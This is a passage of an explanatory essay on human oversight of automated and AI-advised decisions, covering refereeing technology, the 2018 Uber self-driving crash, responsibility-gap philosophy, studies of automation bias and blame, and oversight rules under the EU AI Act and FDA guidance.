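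Egypt also wanted a penalty late in the match, when Mohamed Salah fell after contact with Julián Álvarez. The VAR did not recommend a review. According to World Soccer Talk's *Collina details the controversial plays in Argentina’s victory over Egypt*, Collina replied that Attia had fouled Martínez by treading on him, while Álvarez had reached the ball first and his contact with Salah was normal. This explains the different outcomes, but it depends mostly on the judgement that the contact was "normal".

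The starting point of a review can also determine who looks guilty. In Norway's quarter-final against England, officials disallowed a Norwegian goal because Erling Haaland had pushed Elliot Anderson over before a corner. Angela Schneider and Guanpeng Zhou point out in Western News that the review did not appear to include Anderson's own jostling moments earlier. They propose that FIFA publish a note after major reviews giving the timing, the distance and the reason for intervening. Foy and Clattenburg could still disagree, but Egypt would know the basis for the decision it disputed.

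After the tournament, IFAB's *Circular no. 34* (2026) confirmed that a detailed review of the VAR protocol was coming. It also let other competitions join the World Cup's trial of reviewing fouls before corners and attacking free kicks.

### Wimbledon: when the measurement stopped

In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with Hawk-Eye, a camera system that automatically calls balls out in a recorded voice. On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from leading Sonay Kartal 5–4 in the first set on Centre Court when Kartal hit a ball well past the baseline. Hawk-Eye made no call, Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play.

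After a telephone call, Helwerth announced that the system had failed to track the point and ordered the players to replay it. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, so she led 5–4 instead. Pavlyuchenkova told the umpire that they had stolen the game from her. She later won the set and the match.

Organisers found that someone had switched off tracking on one side of the court by mistake, according to BBC's *'Human error'*. The system missed three calls in that game, two of which Helwerth made himself without knowing that it was off. Sally Bolton, chief executive of the All England Club, which runs the tournament, said that two other officials should have told him (KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech* (2025)). Operators normally shut the system down between matches, but someone had apparently done so during one.

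If the system fails to make a call, the rules require the umpire to make it, and the players replay the point only if he can't tell where the ball landed. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her afterwards that he had seen the ball land out. Bolton assumed Helwerth felt he had not seen it properly. Pat Cash, a former champion, found it "mind-boggling" that Helwerth did not simply call it.

Helwerth had the authority, but he did not know that the system was off. The system is silent when a ball is in, so an umpire cannot tell from silence whether it is working. An umpire who has heard hundreds of correct silences has little reason to doubt the next one. Under the old arrangement, line judges called the ball and players could challenge those calls electronically, so the judges and the electronic system could catch each other's mistakes. In 2025 players had no challenges and no video replay, which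 left only the umpire to catch a mistake.

Within a day of the match, the club removed the operators' ability to switch off tracking manually and said the error could not happen again. This was a reasonable response to that mistake, but it gave umpires no way to know when tracking had failed for another reason. A warning light beside the umpire's chair might have helped more.

Two days later, Hawk-Eye called "fault" in the middle of a rally between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, although Fritz's shot had landed in. The club said the system had not detected the start of the point because a ball boy or girl was still crossing the court as Fritz began to serve. This time tracking was on, and the umpire again had the players replay the point.

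### Should machines measure and people judge?

The case for automating measurement is strong where people can't see well enough. No assistant referee can reliably place two running players to within a few centimetres, and almost nobody proposes going back to judging this by eye. Public arguments also make the technology seem to fail more often than it does, because newspapers had no reason to write about the offside calls that everyone accepted across the World Cup's 104 matches.

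But the line in the television animation can look equally exact whether the call is nearly certain or doubtful. In an invented example, the system's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and attackers in close cases are as likely to be onside as offside. If the system measures an attacker as 4 centimetres offside, the chance that he was offside is about 98%. If it measures him as 1 centimetre offside, the chance is only about 69%.

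Leagues can allow for measurement error by adding a margin. In 2021 the Premier League began drawing thicker lines and treating the attacker as onside if his line overlapped the defender's. This only moves the boundary, so a player just beyond it will feel as unlucky as one who was a toe offside before. But it reduces the number of goals wrongly disallowed for offside.

Technology also influences referees' judgement, because they base it on what the technology shows them. The VAR chooses a replay's angle, speed and starting point, and the slow-motion experiment shows that such choices can affect the punishment. It therefore makes more sense to assign each question to either the technology or the referee than to hand over whole decisions. The system can show that contact occurred, and the referee can watch the incident at normal speed to decide whether it was a foul.

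### Cricket's umpire's call

Cricket allows for measurement error by letting the original decision stand in close cases. A batter is out "leg before wicket" if, among other conditions, the ball hits his leg and would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three posts behind him. Because the leg got in the way, the umpire has to predict where the ball would have gone, and so does the ball-tracking system when a team asks for a review.

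To reverse a "not out" decision, the system must predict that at least half of the ball would have hit the target area around the stumps. To reverse an "out" decision, it must predict that the ball would have missed completely. If it predicts that some of the ball, but less than half, would have hit, the result is "umpire's call", so the original decision stands and the team keeps its review.

Two identical balls can therefore produce different results, depending on the umpire's original decision. Sachin Tendulkar, the former India batter, has argued that the batter should be out if the system shows the ball hitting the stumps at all. The International Cricket Council, the sport's governing body, kept umpire's call after reviewing it in 2021. Anil Kumble, who chaired its cricket committee, said that reviews were meant to correct clear errors while preserving the umpire's role, and that the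 tracking involved prediction.

Whether deferring to the umpire improves accuracy depends on how often he gets close calls right. In another invented case, the tracking system gives a 69% chance that the ball would have hit the stumps, but the umpire said it would have missed. Suppose his errors are unrelated to the system's. If he is right on 80% of such balls, the chance that it would have hit falls to about 36%, so his decision should stand. If he is right on only 55%, the chance is still about 65%, so his decision should be overturned. On the closest balls, umpires may not be much better than chance.

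Deferring to the first decision would probably make offside calls less accurate, because an assistant referee can barely tell whether a sprinting player is 1 centimetre ahead or behind. A league that wanted officials to cancel fewer goals would do better to favour the attacker in every close case, as the Premier League does with its thicker lines, because players in identical positions would then get the same result.

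## Who answers when an AI-advised decision goes wrong

A cricket umpire whose close call stands has made that call himself. When software advises on a decision or carries it out and somebody gets hurt, there may be no one who had enough control to deserve the blame, though someone may be blamed anyway.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

With an ordinary machine, we usually know whom to blame. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, we hold the person who lit it responsible, but if it explodes, we blame the manufacturer. The example is from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, who thought that machines that learn would cause harms for which neither answer is fair. His argument runs roughly as follows:

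1. We can fairly blame a person for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour, so its makers cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. The operator often can't either, because the machine works too fast or has information she lacks.
4. For some harms, there is therefore no maker or operator whom we can fairly blame.

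One of his examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but it could not have predicted that wait. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors.

If an expert checked every output, someone would again be responsible for the decision, but Matthias points out that such checking is often impossible. He discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the software. Implanted defibrillators raise the same difficulty.

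In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow went further, arguing that armies should not use autonomous weapons because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He imagined such a weapon bombing soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the commander who sent it did not choose this one. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Medicine does not require someone to be responsible for every death. We accept that doctors prescribe drugs even though patients sometimes die from reactions that nobody could have foreseen.

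The weakest premise is that makers lack the knowledge they would need to be responsible. Developers of medical software often train a model, test it and then stop it from learning further while hospitals use it. They can measure how often the model is wrong, even though they can't predict which patients it will be wrong about. Matthias says such statistics are no guarantee against errors and so don't settle who is responsible. This seems too strict, because knowing the size of a risk can be enough to make someone responsible for taking it. A drug company doesn't know which patient will have a bad reaction either, but we blame it if it fails to find out how common the reaction is or hides the answer.

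That leaves a smaller gap for cases in which the developer tested the system properly, the hospital used it as intended and the clinician acted sensibly, but an error none of them had reason to expect harmed the patient.

### Can designers and institutions answer for the harm?

Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that responsibility takes several forms, so someone may still be responsible when no one is to blame. We can ask whether an action reflects badly on someone's character, whether they should explain it, or whether they should face a penalty. A hospital can owe a family an explanation of why it chose a sepsis model, even if no individual deserves punishment for the model's mistake.

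If the model misses a case, the developer can say whether it tested the model on similar patients, and the hospital can say who set the alert threshold and when anyone last checked it. The clinician can describe what she saw at the bedside. If the hospital has assigned these tasks explicitly, as Gaube and colleagues recommend, an investigator can ask each person whether she did her task.

However, dividing the work can leave each person only slightly at fault. If a developer, a purchasing committee and a ward manager each make a small, understandable omission and a patient dies as a result, perhaps none of them deserves much blame. The hospital can still explain what happened, compensate the family and change the system, but it can't feel guilty, which may matter to a family that wants someone to be sorry. So Tigard is probably right that somebody can nearly always answer for the harm, and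 Matthias may be right that sometimes no one deserves blame in proportion to it.

John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices wrong somebody whatever we do. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it may feel guilty for years, even if she chose as well as anyone could. Letting a machine choose could spare her that guilt.

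One objection to Danaher's argument is that the people who write the machine's priorities still make the choice, but earlier and about patients they will never meet. That may be easier to bear, but they remain responsible for it, like anyone who writes a rule in advance. A hospital might also describe a choice as tragic when it could have avoided it by buying another bed. The argument is most convincing when every option does serious harm and nobody could reasonably have prevented the dilemma, so it doesn't excuse a company whose car could have braked.

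### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed her. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. She was "on the loop", meaning that the car drove itself while she was supposed to watch and intervene.

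The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
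| 5.6 seconds | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Detects an object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Identifies an emergency but suppresses braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
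| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The system had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but it discarded the record of her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

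Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent the car from braking hard for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. By the time the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. The system also would not brake hard to make a crash less severe if it could not prevent the crash.

Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its standard system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors and had an interest in the result. But the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course, and the standard car either avoided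 the dummy or slowed considerably.

Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds. Records showed that a television show was streaming on her phone for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this. Her lawyers later said she had been checking work messages on a company phone and only listening to the show.

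The NTSB also found serious failings at Uber. Its self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them.

The investigators said the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the system. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their inattention. They also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

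The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Fortune (2019) reports that she also recommended further investigation of Vasquez, and that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Billeaud and Snow reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. If she completes probation, a court could reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

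### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that human operators can absorb blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples were the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, operators had to make sense of confusing information from automated systems, and many public accounts then focused on their mistakes.

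The case for blaming Vasquez is that watching the road was her job and she could have done it. She had been trained, she had a steering wheel and brakes, and company rules banned using a phone. The road was lit and nothing blocked her view. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

The question in the law journal is whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in her situation. Nobody could have done much with an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but Vasquez was supposed to watch the road without waiting for one. Someone whose mind wanders after an hour of watching an empty road has a good excuse, but the excuse is much weaker if they repeatedly look away for several seconds, whichever phone they are looking at.

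The case against blaming Vasquez is that Uber had given her a job people do badly. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. A second operator might have seen Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away. Uber knew its operators sometimes used phones, and it had the means to check.

Uber's later changes also suggest that it could have done more before the crash. When it resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car, which, unlike some of the other changes, required no new engineering. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It had worked with Volvo to keep the standard emergency braking on, and had changed its own software to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than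 four seconds before the original impact.

So Vasquez doesn't fully fit Elish's description, because she had considerable control over whether Herzberg lived. But the outcome was much like a moral crumple zone, because the only person convicted had the least power over how the testing worked. It was fair to hold her responsible, but unfair that she was the only one. Blaming Uber more does not require blaming her less, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

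The official findings don't settle who was most at fault. The prosecutor decided only that there was no basis for a criminal case against the company, and a company can behave badly without committing a crime. The NTSB's finding of "probable cause" doesn't settle it either, because the NTSB does not assign blame.

### Meaningful human control

An organisation can try to design a system so that somebody is properly in control of it from the start, as well as asking whom to blame afterwards. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, defined it more precisely, with two conditions.

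The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one designer or user who understood what it could do and knew that others could rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision. A defibrillator can be under meaningful human control if it shocks only the rhythms the doctor and patient would want it to and the doctor understands its settings. But someone who approves a recommendation she cannot evaluate may have no meaningful control. In Tempe, tracking clearly failed, because everyone involved wanted the car to avoid pedestrians wherever they crossed. Tracing is harder to judge. The engineers presumably understood the software, and some supervisors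 knew about the phones, but it isn't clear that anyone considered the two together.

Suppose a football coach uses a model that recommends substitutions based only on the chance of winning today. The model does not account for his wish to protect a young player's sore knee, but he can correct for this by taking her off. He is then responsible for what happens to her, provided he understands what the model leaves out and expects to have to explain his choice. If the club's owner orders him to follow every recommendation, the owner is responsible instead.

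A surgeon who wants to avoid damaging a duct might use software that shades the areas on her screen where it is safe to cut. The software may have learned what safe tissue looks like from patients with ordinary anatomy, so if her patient has heavy scarring, the shading may no longer track her reason for using it. She needs to know about this weakness to satisfy the tracing condition. If the hospital gave her half an hour's training and never mentioned scarring, the error should trace back mainly to whoever introduced the software. But she can usually stop cutting and look more closely, so she would still be responsible for ignoring a duct she could see.

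The case of the remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus's signals were off is different. The system seems to have tracked the right reason, since it sent her a query about the signals and acted on her answer. Whether the error traces back to her depends on what she could see and whether she knew that the car would drive on because of her reply. If she didn't know, it should trace back to the people who designed a system in which one mistaken answer could send a car past children.

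The tracking condition is hard to apply when people's reasons conflict. If a passenger wants to arrive quickly and a pedestrian wants the car to be cautious, someone has to decide whose reasons count. The tracing condition may also be too easy to satisfy on paper, because a company can nearly always find an engineer who understood the system in general. Like the four conditions for effective oversight, the account is more useful for finding weaknesses in a design than for proving it good enough.

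### Requiring oversight that people cannot perform

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that requiring oversight also does harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. When the system goes wrong, the agency using it and the company that sold it can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

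The Arizona order in force when Uber began testing self-driving cars there had only one requirement about operating them, which was that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, direct its movement if necessary. The order did not address whether that person was likely to be paying attention.

A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required companies testing empty cars to state in writing that the cars could reach a safe condition if the system failed. This was a sensible requirement, but companies with an operator on board were exempt, so Uber did not provide a statement. The state had no process for checking the statements, so one from Uber might have changed nothing.

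Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would review that case before the agency could go ahead. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly criticizes oversight that becomes "procedural theater". He recommends testing whether reviewers still notice failures after they have used a system repeatedly, which would be particularly useful in live settings. Uber's operator, for example, was on her 74th trip, so Uber would have learned little about her oversight by then from a test on the first day.

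The main reply to Green is that a person can be valuable even if she catches few errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles for people in automated decisions, such as justifying a decision and protecting the dignity of those it affects. A family can ask a named doctor why the hospital did not treat their father sooner. Someone with a wrongly suspended licence needs a person who can listen and restore it.

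Being answerable may also make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants in a simulated flying task that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions from the automation. The experiment was short, so it doesn't show that the effect would last through months of uneventful supervision.

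But most of these benefits don't depend on anyone approving decisions as they happen, because explanations and appeals come afterwards, when there is time for them. Pierluigi Collina of FIFA explained World Cup decisions he had not made, and fans could argue with his reasons. A hospital could likewise name a senior doctor to answer for its sepsis software, as long as she can see the records and change how the hospital uses the software. Green could accept all of this, because he objects to relying on people to prevent errors when there is no evidence that they can.

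### How responsible overseers feel

Designers can make an overseer's job easier by removing bad options, but if they remove too many, the overseer may stop feeling responsible. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who monitored videos of a simulated delivery drone. The drone ran into problems such as bad weather ten times, and each time participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of the actions offered or reject them all.

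The screen always showed six actions. Depending on their group, participants could select any of the six, or a simulated AI left only four, two or one available. The correct action was available in the first nine situations, but in the last, every action led to a crash.

People who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than people who could choose from two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and had known less about the situation. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups. People with only one action also decided faster and more accurately, but cutting the choice from six actions to two did not significantly improve accuracy.

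In this task, the design that improved decisions also made people feel less responsible for them. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might respond by adding a meaningless choice. A company could put one useless option next to the recommended one, and the operator might feel much more responsible without gaining any useful control. Being able to reject the recommendation made little difference in practice, because participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

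Nobody could have prevented the final crash, yet participants with two or more actions to choose from tended to feel more responsible for crashes than those with one. Some of this was reasonable, because they had made more mistakes earlier. But having a choice may lead people to blame themselves for outcomes they could not have changed. The study measured feelings about a simulation, and its participants were not trained drone operators, who might judge their own role differently.

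### What mock jurors think of doctors who reject AI advice

Other people's blame has more serious consequences for a doctor than her own feelings do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice.

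When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly if she had followed the advice than if she had rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect her in the same way. Following standard practice normally helps a doctor defend herself, but the AI's contrary advice seems to have removed much of that benefit.

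In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked participants to judge a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. But 73% did when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. Results for a missed lung cancer followed a similar pattern.

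The flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again, so it is partly reasonable to judge her more harshly for ignoring it. But the participants saw only a case in which the AI was right. If most of the AI's flags are false, a careful radiologist will correctly dismiss many of them, and none of those decisions will lead to a lawsuit. Telling participants how often the flags were wrong tended to make them more lenient.

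Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and then discuss the case, which might reduce or strengthen these effects.

### Following a system to avoid blame

A doctor who expects more blame for rejecting the system than for following it may go along with advice that she believes is wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that the system's recommendation is mistaken. If she follows it and it is wrong, she expects an amount of blame F. If she rejects it and it was right, she expects R. To minimise her expected blame, she should follow it when

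pF < (1 − p)R

which is true when p is below R/(F + R). If the two mistakes would harm the patient equally, the patient is better off if she rejects any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. But if she expects three times as much blame for a wrong rejection, she protects herself by following the system until she is 75% sure that it is mistaken. A doctor who is 60% sure would then knowingly give her patient the treatment that is more likely to be wrong.

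Few doctors think only about blame, and some may reject advice because they expect people to call them lazy for following a machine. The mock-juror studies also don't show whether doctors change their decisions. But the pressure can come from managers as well as courts, as it did for the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides. Fear of blame may also explain some football coaches' cautious decisions on fourth down.

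When people follow a system to protect themselves from blame, its records become misleading. A hospital might see that clinicians accept 98% of recommendations and conclude that the software is excellent, even though some of them privately disagreed with recommendations they accepted. The hospital would also lose what those clinicians knew and the software didn't, which made their involvement worthwhile.

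Hospitals can reduce this pressure by reviewing a random sample of decisions, including ones that turned out well, and judging each by what the clinician knew at the time. Reviewers should ask for the clinician's reasons whether she followed the system or rejected it. If only rejections require an explanation, a busy clinician has another reason to agree with the system.

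## What laws and regulators require

In medicine, legislators and regulators decide which duties fall on the hospital, the clinician and the company that made the software. They can require the person overseeing a system to stay alert and take over when needed, her organisation to train and support her, or the manufacturer to show that its product is safe.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own names. Providers must design each high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, online copy of the text as amended in July 2026). They can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for their customers to take, or both.

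As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so both in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements can comply. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

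The article also sets no minimum time for a person to respond. If a system gives a nurse two seconds to cancel its decision, she can override it, but a regulator could reasonably object that she can't oversee it "effectively". A system can meet the requirement to stop in a safe state only if it has one. A ventilator that adjusts a patient's breathing can't simply stop, so its maker would have to provide a fallback, such as a fixed setting.

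Being aware of automation bias may not help much, since training did not fully protect the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

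These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs. An employer that forbids overrides, as some managers in Poland's employment services did, would have trouble showing that its staff had authority. The duties do less to protect an overseer's attention, because "support" could include a manageable workload and regular breaks, but the article mentions neither.

Under the Act, regulators can fine large companies that break these rules up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't put a separate duty on the employee who does the overseeing. However, a self-employed doctor who uses a system in her practice is a deployer, so she would have to meet the organisation's duties as well as oversee the system.

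### Which medical, transport and sporting systems are covered

A system can count as high-risk because it belongs to a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or because people use it for a purpose listed in Annex III.

| System | Where it falls in the Act | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis software that needs an outside safety assessment as a medical device | Annex I, Section A | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
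| Software that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components used to manage road traffic | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |
| Systems that call strikes or offsides, or suggest formations | Neither annex lists them | No |
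| Software that evaluates players or helps decide their contracts | Possibly Annex III, as employment | Possibly, from 2 December 2027 |

Many clinical decision systems fall into the high-risk class because EU medical device law requires them to have an outside assessment. The Copenhagen software for detecting cardiac arrests would probably fall into that class too, as a system for classifying emergency calls.

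The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that most of the Act does not apply directly to the transport products in Section B of Annex I. Lawmakers are supposed to write similar requirements into the separate laws on vehicles, aircraft and ships. Until they do, a driver can't use Article 14 to demand a car that makes it easier for her to intervene. Cable cars and recreational boats are in Section A, so some of their safety systems may come directly under Article 14 even though an airliner's do not.

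For many products, the legal requirements depend on whether the AI is a "safety component", meaning that its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that its failure would endanger them. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI that saves energy by making a gas boiler burn more efficiently is a safety component if a fault could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. The draft also counts errors of timing as failures, which matters for live systems, where a correct answer can be useless if it comes a second late.

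A wrong offside call doesn't normally endanger anyone. It may cost a club money and embarrass the referee, but the draft excludes purely financial loss and harm to reputation. None of the areas in Annex III covers refereeing or match tactics either. Article 14 therefore wouldn't prevent FIFA from letting its offside system make every call without a person's approval, or Wimbledon from doing the same with Hawk-Eye.

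Clubs should be more careful with software that evaluates their players as employees. Annex III covers systems for evaluating workers' performance, allocating tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits, and deciding on promotion or dismissal. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, such a system may be high-risk even if a manager formally makes the decision, provided its output heavily influences the manager. A model that recommends ending a player's contract could therefore qualify.

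A substitution model is harder to classify, because it might be a tactical tool or a system that allocates work according to how individual players behave. The Commission's guidelines won't settle the question, because they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. Software that diagnoses a player's concussion may instead be a medical device.

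### Later dates and older systems

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products under Annex I. The 2026 amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. A company that first sells a type of sepsis software in the EU before August 2028 can keep selling identical copies after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

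This exemption may not last long for software that needs frequent retraining, though that depends largely on which changes count as significant. It also gives companies a reason not to change old designs. A company that wanted to add a better warning screen might have to decide whether the improvement was worth bringing the whole product under the new rules.

The European Parliament and Council also allowed the Commission to limit some requirements, including Article 14, for Section A products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. The amendments softened the Act's general duty on staff training. Companies must still help their staff understand AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendments did not change Article 26's stricter rule for overseers.

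### US medical software that a clinician can check

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate medical software depends mainly on whether the software counts as a device. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, reasoning that a professional who can check the advice doesn't need the same protection from it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains four criteria for this exemption. Software has to meet all of them:

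1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns in repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a published guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for those recommendations herself, so that she doesn't mainly rely on them.

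Many live systems fail the first criterion regardless of how much time the clinician has. Software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy fails because it analyses images, and software that looks for deterioration in hourly heart-rate readings fails because it analyses a pattern.

The FDA doesn't consider software intended for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the reasons for the advice. It adds in its guidance that automation bias increases in urgent situations, since people can't consider other information properly. It cites only a 2004 conference paper for this, but the claim fits the later experiment with uncrewed vehicles, in which people used advice less accurately under time pressure.

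In the guidance's examples, whether software can avoid enforcement often depends on how soon someone has to act. Software that uses routine information to predict a patient's risk of heart trouble can avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A tool that recommends care for chronic back pain can also avoid it, but a tool for back pain that may need immediate treatment after an accident cannot.

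However, there is no fixed cut-off. Software that suggests several options for intravenous fluids based on a hospital patient's daily blood tests can still qualify for the exemption. That decision may also be due the same day, but the clinician has time to compare the options and look at the results. The length of the review relative to the time available for the decision is what matters, and the guidance would be easier to apply if it stated this.

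The guidance's list of devices includes software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis or stroke and alert a clinician. The clinician may be free to dismiss a sepsis alarm, but that doesn't exempt its maker from regulation.

### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The FDA's 2022 guidance discussed urgency mainly under the third criterion. The agency held that software supporting time-critical decisions did more than give a recommendation. New guidance on 6 January 2026 changed this explanation, and a correction on 29 January deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

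Urgent software is still not exempt after the deletion, because the fourth criterion excludes it and the sepsis alarm example remains in the text. The FDA now gives a better reason for excluding it. A sepsis alert may be only a recommendation, but a clinician who must act on it at once can't check it independently.

The FDA has relaxed its policy on software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a specific diagnosis or a risk score for a particular disease generally failed the third criterion. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The rules still apply to such software, and the agency could change its mind because guidance is not binding. The change mostly helps tools for slower decisions, because tools for urgent decisions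 still fail the fourth criterion.

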